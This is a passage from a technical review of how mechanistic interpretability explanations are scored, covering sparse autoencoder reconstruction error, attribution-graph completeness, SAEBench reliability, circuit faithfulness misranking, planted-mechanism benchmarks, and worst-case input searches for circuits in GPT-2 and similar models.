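This conversion gives a much better sense of how much the spliced model has lost, but it requires knowing how loss depends on compute for that family of models. It is also still based on average loss, so omitting a mechanism that adds 0.0001 to the loss, like the rare trigger described earlier, would leave about 99.9% of the compute under the same assumption. And a damaged large model may fail on different inputs from an intact smaller model with the same loss.

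Squared error can predict the spliced-in loss fairly well when little else varies. Gao and colleagues found a clean relationship between the two for dictionaries that differed only in size. The relationship broke down when they changed the number of active features after training. It also depended on the type of dictionary, and their own type gave a lower loss at the same squared error. Squared error is therefore reasonable for comparing two sizes of one design but riskier for comparing different designs.

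### Do reconstruction errors hurt more than random ones?

An early test on GPT-2 small suggested that the variance a dictionary leaves unexplained is not harmless noise. Moving an activation to its reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. A dictionary that explains 90% of the variance may therefore still miss information that affects the model's predictions.

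Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed this result but argued that the comparison was unfair. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a step in a uniformly random direction is unlike the changes the model normally encounters. Lee and Heimersheim instead took steps along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with the same overall pattern of variation. Over about 2 million tokens, these steps generally changed the predictions about as much as reconstruction errors did, although the match varied considerably between layers.

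So the errors are probably not unusually harmful for their size. This is only mildly reassuring, because they do about as much damage as replacing part of one activation with part of another, and those parts presumably carry information the model uses.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a linear map that predicts the reconstruction error from the original activation. On activations not used for fitting, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error across dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities. Pure noise would be unpredictable, so the dictionaries were missing large, regular parts of the activations.

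New dictionaries trained on the part that the map could not predict had worse reconstructions and less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part. But both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

### Whether larger dictionaries remove the remainder

Larger dictionaries reduce the total error. But in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the unpredictable part of the error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, if the number of active features was held fixed. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so the average fraction of variance explained can rise while a particular kind of input remains poorly explained.

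Gao and colleagues had already found that their results fitted better if they assumed an error that no increase in size would remove. For dictionaries with n features, k of them active, they fitted the normalised error as

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The second term does not contain n, so it sets a floor on the error. With 32 active features, that floor is 0.20, and the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,000 features and 0.30 for one of 16 million. Making the dictionary about 120 times as large therefore raises the variance explained from 58% to 70%, and no dictionary of this type could get beyond 80% without more active features. This extrapolates from a fit at one layer of GPT-4, so the exact ceiling is uncertain.

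Zaher and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 844 dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The error fell with dictionary size at different rates in different layers, and the geometry of the activations helped to predict these differences. Their explanation is that every feature is a straight direction, while activations may lie on curved surfaces. For example, some models represent the days of the week in a circle. A dictionary has to approximate such a curve with straight pieces, and if only a few features are active at once, some error may remain however large the dictionary is. In experiments on 150 artificial surfaces, the number of dimensions determined how fast the error fell, and the curvature determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. The evidence for a floor on the error in the Gemma models is weaker, because only a few layers had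 dictionaries of enough different sizes to estimate one.

Some of the unexplained variance may reflect too little training. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) fitted the variance explained at one layer of Llama-3.1 8B as a function of dictionary size and amount of training data. A fit to three smaller dictionaries predicted the score of a larger one well when the larger one had trained on 1.28 billion tokens, but less well when it had trained on fewer. A low score from an undertrained dictionary is weak evidence of how much variance a better one could explain.

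However, even an optimal dictionary can leave out a real feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that this can be a stable solution if the missing feature varies widely while the dictionary's own features are inactive. An optimal dictionary may also merge a specific concept into a general one, such as "labrador" into "dog", and either problem can occur without a low score.

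One practical response to an incomplete reconstruction is to search the part it misses. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that first reconstructs a model's activations from an existing collection of features. The fraction of variance unexplained measures how much the collection misses. A second dictionary is then trained only on that remainder, and the auditors examine the candidate features it produces. This seems a sensible use of the measurement, as long as nobody assumes that a small remainder is safe.

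### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Errors build up when researchers replace many layers at once. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest version had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, but the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only prompts for which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, the best reconstruction error was 21.7%.

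To study a single prompt, the researchers add the part of each MLP output that the transcoder misses back in as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from every other, at the values they had on that prompt. The patched model reproduces every activation and output exactly, however poor the transcoder is, so comparing outputs no longer tests the transcoder. They draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how strongly the prompt's tokens, the features and the error nodes influence later features and the output, and measure how much of the influence comes from error nodes.

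The calculation takes the absolute size of each arrow and rescales the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its arrows. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives plain definitions of the two resulting scores:

- The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that travels entirely through features.
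- The completeness score is the share of each node's inputs that come from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

If a chain runs from a token through three features to the output, and 10% of the input at every step comes from an error node, then completeness is 90%, because each node has 90% of its inputs explained. The replacement score is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, because a path must avoid errors at all four steps. Completeness gives more credit for partial progress, while the replacement score is closer to measuring whether someone can trace the computation from beginning to end.

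Ameisen and colleagues show two graphs for the same prompt. The one built with a cross-layer transcoder has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The other, built with a separate transcoder for each layer, has a completeness score of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37. Cross-layer transcoders tend to produce shorter paths, so there are fewer points where errors can enter.

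Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may be wrong. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer version showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version showed this as a single early step. If the original model uses the longer path, the cross-layer graph misdescribes it, even though a shorter path can still raise the replacement score.

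Neither score measures how the model forms its attention patterns, because those are held fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and the graph traced this answer to a feature marking B as the correct option. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step ran through attention. A graph could therefore score close to 1 on both measures and still omit the step someone wanted to understand.

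A patched model can also respond differently from the original when its activations are changed. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a normalised squared error of about 0.4, but they diverged a lot over subsequent layers. Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions, but there were signs that they predicted the direction of these effects slightly worse.

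The researchers found the scores useful for tracking improvements in dictionaries and for flagging prompts that the method handles badly, but did not treat them as quantities to optimise for their own sake. One such prompt was a disguised request to write malware, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had set off the refusal. The scores are valuable here because readers can see from a graph full of error nodes that they should not rely on it, whereas they could not tell from the dictionary's average reconstruction error that this particular prompt was a problem.

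### SAEBench and the case for reconstruction scores

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether dictionaries with better reconstruction also have other desirable properties. They applied SAEBench, which combines eight kinds of evaluation, to more than 200 dictionaries of seven types. Besides loss recovered, SAEBench measures, for example, whether a language model can use a feature's description to predict when the feature will be active, and whether features keep separate concepts apart.

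The clearest disagreement involved Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn a small dictionary nested inside larger ones, so that general features have to work without the specialised ones. In the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, they did best on five of the eight evaluations but reconstructed activations somewhat worse than the leading types. Their main advantage is reducing absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. An absorbed "starts with S" feature, for example, might be active on 95% of the words that start with S and inactive on the rest for no obvious reason. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a test on Gemma 2 2B in which a Matryoshka dictionary cut an absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less variance, so anyone choosing by variance explained would have rejected it.

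Increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features produced a similar conflict. Loss recovered generally improved, but absorption got worse in every type of dictionary, though only slightly in Matryoshka ones.

Karvonen and colleagues still consider good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary, though not sufficient. This is reasonable, because a dictionary that discards much of what the model uses cannot support a complete explanation, however clear its features are.

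A stronger defence is that the alternatives are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six SAEBench evaluations by repeating them with different random seeds and by following dictionaries through training. Two evaluations that test concept separation by ablating features could give a dictionary lower scores the longer it trained. When the dictionaries were variants of the same design, the metrics' rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08. None of the metrics distinguished dictionaries as clearly and steadily as squared error did.

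This makes squared error good for checking that training is working, but its steadiness does not show that it measures understanding. Chanin notes that a metric can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

A comparison with circuits suggests that easier reconstruction only partly indicates a simpler mechanism. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, further trained two copies of GPT-2 small, one normally and one to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs. The resistant copy's activations were slightly easier to reconstruct, with 2.65% less squared error, and 26% fewer features were active at the relevant positions of the IOI prompts. If easier reconstruction meant a simpler mechanism, the resistant copy's IOI circuit should have been smaller at every level of faithfulness.

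| Faithfulness required | Connections, normal version | Connections, resistant version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% the version with the easier activations needed about twice as many connections, but at 95% it needed only an eighth as many. The search tried only a fixed set of circuit sizes, so the counts are approximate, but the reversal is too large to come from that alone.

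## Tests in which the better explanation is known

When two scores disagree about which explanation of an ordinary model is better, there is usually no way to tell which score is right. Some researchers therefore test the scores on cases where they already know the better explanation, either from a separate measurement or because they built the mechanism into the model, and check whether each score ranks that explanation first.

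### Misranking among circuits of equal size

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* describes such a test for circuits, starting from 14 that others had already identified. Four came from language-model tasks: IOI, completing an acronym, completing the documentation of a Python function, and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year than the first. The other ten came from *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Its creators trained each transformer to carry out a computation in particular components, so they knew in advance where the mechanism was.

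The researchers then replaced between one component and 75% of each circuit with components from outside it. This produced many altered circuits of the same size as the original, so none could do better or worse just by keeping more or less of the model.

They measured each circuit in two ways, on different prompts. F is its faithfulness, based on KL divergence, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Q is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, including the model's mistakes. (For Greater-Than, any later year counts as correct.) If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the other one, faithfulness misranks the pair when

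Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

The researchers always measured Q with resampling, but they measured F with three types of ablation. The table gives the percentage of pairs of altered circuits that each version of F misranked.

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
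| Ten InterpBench models | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

Random guessing would misrank about half of all pairs, so zero ablation did no better than chance on the Greater-Than circuits and worse than chance on two of the InterpBench models. Its mistakes on the Greater-Than circuits were also large. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness had a Q that was 25.5 percentage points lower on average under zero ablation, compared with 1.2 points under resampling.

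Random swaps produce many obviously bad circuits, which makes ranking easier. The researchers therefore also ran four automated search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method returned. On the language-model tasks, with resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

Most of these mistakes were small, however. Among the 959 misranked pairs, the median difference in Q was 0.67 points, and only 36 pairs differed by 5 points or more. The researchers calculated Q from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Some of these pairs would probably change order if Q were calculated from another 100 prompts. The rates count every difference in Q, however small, so they overstate how often a researcher would end up with a much worse circuit.

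### Context distortion

The paper attributes misranking to context distortion. The components inside a circuit still read some of the signals that ablation replaces, so they operate under conditions they would not normally encounter.

Suppose a component in the circuit fires only if its inputs total more than 10. A component outside the circuit always supplies 8, and another inside it supplies 5 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In the full model the totals are 13 and 8, so the first component fires only for "yes". Zero ablation removes the 8, so the totals become 5 and 0 and the first component never fires. The circuit fails the test even though it contains everything that distinguishes "yes" from "no".

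Resampling would not cause this failure, because the replacement signal would also be 8. But a resampled signal can conflict with what the circuit computes from the current prompt.

To test the explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs from the automated searches. In each pair, Q differed by at least 0.5 points and faithfulness gave the wrong order on two separate sets of prompts. They restored the full model's normal signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and measured faithfulness again. They tried up to 50 selections per pair, and counted a success only if the same selection also corrected the order on prompts they had not used in the search. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, a selection at the smallest level they tried was enough, and the median selection had 17 connections.

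This is good evidence that the replacement signals affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that they caused these particular mistakes, because the researchers did not run matched random controls. If a similar search could turn correct rankings into wrong ones just as easily, the result would mainly show that the ranking of similar circuits is fragile. Restored signals can also give a circuit information it would not have computed itself, so the paper treats restoration as a diagnostic, not a new score.

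### Is the yardstick right?

Calling these cases misrankings assumes that Q identifies the better circuit. But Q also comes from an ablation experiment, so any distortion from resampling affects Q as well as F. When F uses zero ablation, a reversal shows only that zero ablation and resampling disagree, unless there is some other reason to trust resampling.

KL divergence and Q can disagree even when both use resampling, because they measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Anna" a probability of 51% and "Tom" 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another 90% and 10%. The first circuit has a KL divergence of 0.0008 and the second 0.49, so the first is much more faithful. But only the second gives "Anna" the higher probability, as the full model does, so it has the higher Q. Over many prompts like this one, the pair would count as misranked, although the first circuit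 is arguably the better description of the model.

Other common measures of faithfulness, based on how strongly the circuit favours the right answer, misranked pairs about as often as KL divergence did. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits from the automated searches on language-model tasks, all three measures ranked the circuit with the lower Q first. These cases are less likely to be specific to KL divergence, though the difference was less than 5 points in all but 144 of them.

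The InterpBench models give a more independent check, because their creators planted the mechanism. Across 1,769 comparisons between a planted circuit and an altered version of it, faithfulness under resampling misranked 50 (2.8%), none of them with a difference in Q of 5 points or more. Faithfulness under zero ablation misranked 539 (30.5%), and in 364 of these Q differed by at least 5 points. In one model, the planted circuit reproduced 99.9% of the full model's answers, but zero ablation ranked 72% of the altered versions above it. Those versions reproduced, on average, 61 percentage points fewer of the answers.

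The case against zero ablation is strong. With resampling, faithfulness seems good at rejecting badly damaged circuits but unreliable for choosing between two good ones. The paper limits its claim to a failure to identify the circuit that better reproduces behaviour, because a circuit can give all the right answers without containing the mechanism the model uses.

### 45,543 explanations of one small network

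In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked how many different explanations can pass the usual tests perfectly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit.

They began as most circuit research does, by finding a circuit first and interpreting it afterwards. When they ran each circuit on its own, 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

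They also tried the opposite approach, proposing an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One of their two algorithms computes XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both", and the other as "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first". They tested whether some neurons represent an intermediate step of an algorithm by replacing those neurons' activations with activations from another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

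Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so the totals include many minor variants. But the two XOR algorithms have different intermediate steps, and a perfect score was not enough to distinguish them.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit-first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some hope that language models, which do many things with the same components, will also have fewer explanations.

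The researchers do not insist that an explanation be unique. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. For people who want a single explanation, the researchers suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every part left out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because an entirely different one may need only one more neuron.

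The pragmatic view is reasonable when the tests cover every case that matters. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation that is right on all four cannot be wrong about the network's answers. But tests of a language model cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and two explanations that agree on every test may disagree about a prompt nobody has tried. A safety team relying on one of them would want to know which is right. The difference also matters to anyone who plans to edit the network, because the two explanations would lead them to change different neurons.

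### When two explanations count as the same

If many explanations fit one network, it would help to know which of them differ in substance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition compares all the networks that implement each interpretation, so it doesn't matter that a single network may fit several interpretations.

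Nobody can list every network in such a family, so they estimate equivalence from samples, without having to state what either interpretation is. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once for each model, and s is the number of times that a model is closer to its own variant. The score, which they call congruity, is

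1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models use the same mechanism, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time. Then s is about n and the score is about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on networks whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries, and they made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy was little help in telling which algorithm a network used. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but it averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

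They also compared real language models on IOI. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families.

This could save much repeated work, since an explanation of a small model might carry over to a large one with the same mechanism. But congruity does not test whether the explanation of the small model is correct. Measuring it also requires having already found the circuit, because altering a component that matters would produce a variant with a different mechanism. Intermediate values are also hard to interpret. GPT-2's general next-word prediction had a congruity of 0.48 with its identification of parts of speech, slightly higher than the figure for two different ways of sorting a list.

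### Dictionaries that miss planted features

Researchers can test sparse autoencoders in a similar way, by generating artificial activations from features they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each activation. They gave the autoencoders every advantage, including the correct total number of features and the correct number of active ones.

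In the more realistic version of the experiment, some features were much more common than others. A feature counted as recovered if one of the dictionary's directions closely matched it. All four types of dictionary explained 71% of the variance, but the best type recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%. Variance explained therefore couldn't be used to identify the best dictionary. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones, which is a bad bias for safety work, where the feature of interest may be a rare trigger.

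When every feature was equally common, the same three types still explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's result to its stricter limit on the number of active features, which allows fewer other ways of reconstructing the same activations.

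Planted features also make it possible to check other scores. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data with a more realistic structure, in which some features occur together and some can occur only when a more general one does. It measures recovery by pairing dictionary directions w with true directions d, each used at most once, and averaging how closely the pairs align:

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |w · d|.

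L is the number of features in the dictionary, N is the number of true features, and all directions have length 1. A perfect dictionary scores 1.

Chanin used this data to check three of the SAEBench evaluations on 35 trained dictionaries and one perfect dictionary, built from the true features.

- Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the features linked to the unwanted concept are ablated. At its standard setting, it ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones.
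- Targeted probe perturbation measures whether ablating the features for one category damages the classifier for that category more than the others. At its standard setting, its correlation with MCC was −0.03.
- Sparse probing measures how well a few features can predict a concept. Its correlation with MCC was between 0.48 and 0.87 when the dictionary was large enough to include at least some of the relevant features. But accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost every dictionary at the standard setting, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

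Sparse probing is the only one of the three that seems usable, and it stops distinguishing between dictionaries long before they are perfect.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, but researchers can still compare a trained dictionary with one that had little chance to learn any. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping parts of them at or near random values. In one version, the feature directions stayed random. In another, the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, kept its random weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

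The soft-frozen dictionaries did nearly as well as normal ones. In the paper's main comparison, they scored 0.79 against the normal dictionaries' 0.85 on variance explained, 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from its description, and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing. On a test of editing individual facts, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

A soft-frozen dictionary can still learn a lot, so these results are less bad for sparse autoencoders than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature perpendicular to that starting direction. Two random directions in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions usually have a similarity close to zero, so 0.6 is a substantial match.

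The dictionaries with fully random directions are a cleaner control, and some scores did separate them from normal ones. One random dictionary explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the normal version. On the editing test, the random dictionaries scored 0.57–0.62 and the normal ones about 0.72–0.74. Sparse probing separated them much less, and at one setting both versions scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

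The 58% from random directions is also a useful baseline, and is much harder to beat than guessing the mean. The normal dictionary removes (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 64%, of the error that random directions leave.

The restricted dictionaries also contained features that looked meaningful, such as one for words expressing kindness and positive traits. A clear description that predicts when a feature is active is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that feature. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They suggest that any new type of dictionary should be required to beat these baselines by a wide margin.

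### From planted models to large ones

Planted mechanisms are simpler than the ones in large models, so failing a test on them is stronger evidence than passing one. *InterpBench* argues that if a circuit-finding method cannot find the right circuit in a small model built to contain it, there is little reason to trust the method on a frontier model. Similarly, if a score ranks a perfect dictionary below 11 imperfect ones, its users need a good reason to think it works better on a real model.

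A score that does well on planted models may still fail on real ones. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, faithfulness under resampling misranked 18.0% of pairs from the automated searches on language-model tasks, but 8.7% on InterpBench. The two sets also differ in their tasks and candidate circuits, so the gap may not be due to realism alone, but it is a reason not to assume that InterpBench error rates apply to real models.

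Results can also depend on how researchers design the artificial data. Chanin found that the correlation between spurious correlation removal and MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the same artificial model. Testing only the most favourable variation would have made the score look excellent. Both sets of artificial activations are sums of straight feature directions, so they cannot be used to test how a score behaves if a real model represents something as a curve.

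It is harder to say whether large models also have a huge number of explanations, as the XOR network does. Méloux and colleagues tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Those layers were still tiny, with three neurons each. The researchers accept that the problem might disappear in language models, but argue that anyone who thinks so should have to show why. That seems fair when someone wants to base a safety decision on a single explanation, since a high score does not rule out a very different explanation that scores just as well.

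## Searching for the inputs on which an explanation fails

Two explanations that do equally well on typical inputs may differ on unusual ones, so researchers sometimes search for the inputs on which an explanation does worst. The search produces an error for each input tried, and there are several ways to turn those errors into a score.

### From the mean to the maximum

The 99th percentile is the error that only 1% of inputs exceed. A tail average is the mean error over the worst inputs, such as the worst 1%. The maximum found is the largest error the search found.

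Suppose a network relies on ten mechanisms, each of which matters on a different 0.3% of inputs. Omitting a mechanism from the explanation causes an error of 10 on those inputs and no error elsewhere. The table shows the true value of each score as a researcher discovers the mechanisms.

| Mechanisms found | Mean | 99th percentile | Average of worst 1% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
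| Six | 0.12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Seven | 0.09 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Nine | 0.03 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| All ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean error falls by the same amount with each mechanism discovered. The percentile falls only when the seventh is discovered. The tail average stays the same for the first six and then falls steadily, so it is a good measure of progress once the common failures have been dealt with. Very rare failures still barely affect it. If the only omission left is a trigger that causes an error of 10 on one input in 100,000, the average of the worst 1% is 0.01.

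The scores also need different numbers of samples. The mean needs the fewest, and 1,000 independent samples are often enough to estimate it well. For percentiles, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many samples give an upper bound at a chosen confidence. With 1,049 independent samples, for example, the sixth-largest error is at or above the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. The largest error among 299 samples also gives such a bound, but it may be far above the percentile. With 1,000 samples, a tail average over the worst 1% includes only ten errors. No number of random samples is enough for the maximum unless researchers know how rare the worst inputs are.

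### What a clean random sample rules out

Suppose researchers call any error above some threshold a failure, and they see no failures in N independent random inputs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. They can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that makes this chance less than 5%. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N.

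After 10,000 inputs without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.03%. At one billion queries a day, that would be 300,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, researchers would need three billion inputs without a failure. If each undetected failure had an error of 10 and all other errors were zero, a failure rate of 0.03% would give a mean error of only 0.003, but an average error of 0.3 over the worst 1% of inputs.

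The rule requires independent draws from the distribution that matters. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested a million pairs, made by combining 1,000 inputs with 1,000 sources of replacement signals. They suggest a cautious count of 1,000 independent samples, because the pairs overlap. With that count, a run without failures would have put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, not 0.0003%.

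### A million pairs for each of three circuits

Their study, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, covered the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small and a circuit for completing Python documentation in a four-layer model. They ran each circuit with resampling ablation and compared its output with the full model's using KL divergence:

D = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t)).

P(t) is the model's probability for token t, Q(t) is the circuit's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the model gives "Anna" a probability of 100% and the circuit gives it 1%, D is ln 100, or about 4.6.

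The researchers who found the circuits had tested them with closely matched replacement prompts. For IOI, the replacement kept the original's place and object and changed only the names. In their main test, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let any prompt supply the replacement signals for any other. They argued that this was fair because the published explanation of IOI does not involve the place or the object. They repeated the test with matched prompts.

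| Circuit | Replacement prompts | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Maximum found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 12.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 5.34 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 10.58 | 12.07 |
| Python documentation | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 7.33 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 5.31 |
| Greater-Than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

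With unmatched prompts, the IOI circuit does badly enough on average to show that something is missing. The results with matched prompts are a better reason to look at the largest errors, because the mean error is a respectable 0.59 but the maximum is 15 times as high.

The worst cases also suggest that parts of the model outside the IOI and documentation circuits may carry information that affects the answer. In the worst unmatched IOI case, Sean gives a basketball to someone and the model correctly continues with "Tiffany", but the circuit prefers "them". The replacement prompt mentions Samuel, Adam and Daniel, and "them" would be a natural way to continue it. Seven of the documentation circuit's ten worst pairs use the same replacement prompt, and the circuit tends to predict "file", a word that appears in that prompt but not in the original.

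In the ten worst matched IOI cases, the circuit always output the giver's name instead of the recipient's, although the model got all ten right. Seven of the ten involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspected that some components outside the circuit activate only in romantic contexts. Grouping all the unmatched pairs by object supported the pattern, but basketballs also appeared among the worst cases, so romance probably doesn't explain all the failures.

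The Greater-Than circuit's failures were milder. It did worst when the input had a year late in the century, such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, and the replacement year ended in 01, which allows almost any answer. Even in the ten worst unmatched cases, the circuit's top answer was the same as the model's.

Zhang and colleagues have since found more evidence that the object matters in IOI. They studied 137 of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduced only after some omitted heads were restored. When they replaced what those heads read from the object word with what the heads would have read from "snack", the correct answer returned on 107 prompts. The experiment does not show which property of the object matters. It also concerns the model's mistakes, whereas the ten worst matched cases were mistakes by the circuit alone. But both studies suggest that the original explanation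 should have included the object.

The largest error found can also mislead, because it depends on a single input. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit may agree with the model on one input by coincidence while computing a very different function. Adding correct connections could then worsen the match on that input even though the circuit as a whole gets closer to the model. The largest error could therefore rise when an explanation improves, so it is safer to investigate the worst cases than to rank circuits by them.

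### The worst permitted swap

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew their inputs at random and then looked at the largest errors. An adversary can instead choose the test. Ordinary causal scrubbing averages over random permitted swaps, while the adversarial form uses the ones that do the most damage. A true hypothesis should pass under any permitted swap.

This idea has two versions, which can give different answers. In the first, the adversary forbids some swaps by adding claims to the hypothesis, and the test still averages over random swaps from those that remain. In the second, the adversary picks the worst replacement for each input.

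The earlier cancellation example, with its false hypothesis that a fourth number (+1 or −1) does not matter, shows the difference. Suppose the adversary uses the first version and allows swaps only within certain groups of inputs. Within any group, a random swap is as likely to change +1 to −1 as the reverse, so the gains and losses still cancel, the average loss stays at 2, and the false hypothesis passes.

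In the second version, the adversary leaves the fourth number unchanged when it is +1, which gives a loss of 2, and changes it to +1 when it is −1, which gives a loss of 4. The average loss is 3, compared with the model's 2, so the hypothesis fails.

The researchers who described the cancellation problem expected a maximum to avoid it, but warned that a maximum would be less smooth and give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. The ten mechanisms above are an example of this.

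### Letting an adversary restore what was left out

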